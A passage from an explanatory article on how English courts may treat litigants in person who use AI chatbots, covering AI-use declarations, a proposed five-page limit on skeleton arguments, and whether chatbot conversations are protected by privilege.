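| Supplemental bundle | No AI rule | None for existing emails; possibly one for a note containing his own evidence |
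| Cross-examination plan | No AI rule | None, as it is for his own use |
| Formal witness statement | Statement of truth | Yes, if the new rule covers litigants in person and small claims |

Bundles are the easiest documents to deal with, because a model that puts 100 pages of emails in order has not written any of them. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) says that uses such as transcription and spell checking do not require a declaration, and numbering pages seems no different.

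It is less certain what the rules will require for skeleton arguments. Lawyers are exempt because they take professional responsibility for what they file, but Hopkins had no professional duties. The rule committee could therefore require more from a litigant without a lawyer than from SSE's barrister. It might ask such litigants to confirm that they have looked up every case they cite, which would be more useful to the judge than knowing which chatbot they used.

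The witness declaration could affect litigants most, because they are often the main witnesses in their own cases. A claimant who asked Claude to write the whole story of a billing dispute might be unable to sign the declaration truthfully. But most of the general rules on written evidence do not apply to small claims, so the committee would need to say whether the declaration would. Requiring it would add another form to a procedure meant to be simple. Without it, a judge might not know whether the account came from the claimant or the model, although a few questions at the hearing would often clear that up.

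### The 300-page skeleton argument and the five-page limit

The 300-page skeleton argument came from an employment case, Hancox v Kenneth Sutherland and Others. The claimant used ChatGPT to write it for his appeal after a tribunal struck out his claim, according to Employment Cases Update's *practice and procedure*.

Birss suggested a remedy in a speech to legal regulators shortly before he became Master of the Rolls. Rose (2026), in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*, reports that he proposed giving litigants in person perhaps five pages to explain their case, with as many exhibits as they wanted. He called this "incredibly simple" and pointed out that the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeal already have page limits. He said "I propose to do it", but the limit is not yet a rule.

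At two minutes a page, a judge would need ten hours to read 300 pages and ten minutes to read five. The limit would also save time for the other side, which has to read everything before answering. To keep a document short, the writer has to decide what matters, which a chatbot will not do unless asked.

Birss said that litigants who use AI often explain their cases more clearly and make more relevant points than they would have without it. He thought a real lawyer would be far better, but many of these people would never see one, so a chatbot is an improvement on what they had before. This is one judge's impression rather than a measurement, and the judge in CX's case had the opposite experience. Both could be right, because a model can organise a muddled story but can also make a simple one harder to follow by adding legal language.

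If exhibits were unlimited, a litigant could get around a page limit by writing five pages and attaching a 295-page AI commentary as "Exhibit 1". The court would have to distinguish evidence, such as emails and bills, from more argument. A page limit would also reduce the number of false citations that fit without preventing them, since five pages have room for ten invented cases.

A more serious problem is that people without lawyers often don't know which facts matter. Someone cutting 12 pages to five might keep an angry paragraph about customer service and remove the date they reported a disconnected meter. A chatbot can make the cuts in seconds, but it may also drop that date. The judge could ask about the missing date at a hearing, but not if the court decided the claim on paper.

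A page limit that applied only to litigants in person would also be hard to justify, because SSE's barrister could then have written 20 pages in answer to Hopkins's five. Birss's comparison with the higher courts suggests a better approach, since their limits apply to lawyers too. A judge could allow extra pages in an unusually complicated case.

Five pages would probably have been enough for Hopkins, with his 100-page bundle attached as exhibits.

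### What happens to case papers put into a chatbot

The guidance for judges tells them to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the whole world. It says they should do this even if they turn off the chat history, which should stop the provider from using the text for training.

Judges hold other people's private information, so they have good reason to be strict. A litigant has more freedom with their own documents. Hopkins could decide for himself whether to upload his electricity bills, although removing the account numbers first would have taken little effort. Letters about a medical condition or a child call for more caution, as do papers containing someone else's details.

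If Hopkins had accepted SSE's settlement offer and its confidentiality clause, uploading the agreement to an AI to ask what it meant could arguably have breached the clause. It is safer to ask before signing, with the names and sums removed, unless the company has already made the negotiations confidential.

The other risk is that the company might get hold of the claimant's chats with the AI. If a claimant had asked, "The bills didn't really affect my credit score, but can I claim for it anyway?", SSE's barrister could have read that out to undermine the claim.

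In English law, legal advice privilege normally protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. It does not cover chats with a chatbot, because a chatbot is not a lawyer. Litigation privilege is more promising, because a person without a lawyer can rely on it. It can protect confidential communications made mainly for a court case that has started or that someone reasonably expects, so a litigant could argue that it covers months of chats about how to beat SSE.

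Confidentiality is the weak point. If a court agreed with the judges' guidance that typing into a public chatbot amounts to publication, the litigant would probably lose the protection. A court might instead treat the chats like notes in an online document, which do not become public just because a technology company stores them. The guidance is advice to judges about security and does not settle the question.

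Even lawyers are unsure whether they must disclose the detailed instructions they give an AI system when searching documents for a case. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports a debate on this question and wants official guidance or a court decision confirming that privilege will generally protect the instructions. Birss also named confidentiality and privilege among the unresolved issues with AI.

On the small claims track the risk is fairly small because the general disclosure rules do not apply, so Hopkins did not have to give SSE his chats unless the court specifically ordered it. If he had claimed £5,000 for harassment and the court had moved the case to another track, those rules might have covered his chats, and whether they were privileged could have mattered a great deal.

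Courts expect a party to a larger claim to keep relevant documents once a dispute is heading for court, so deleting embarrassing chats is not safe. Litigants can reduce the risk by asking about the law in general terms and leaving out anything they would not want the other side to read. The advice will then be less specific and won't cover any awkward facts they left out.
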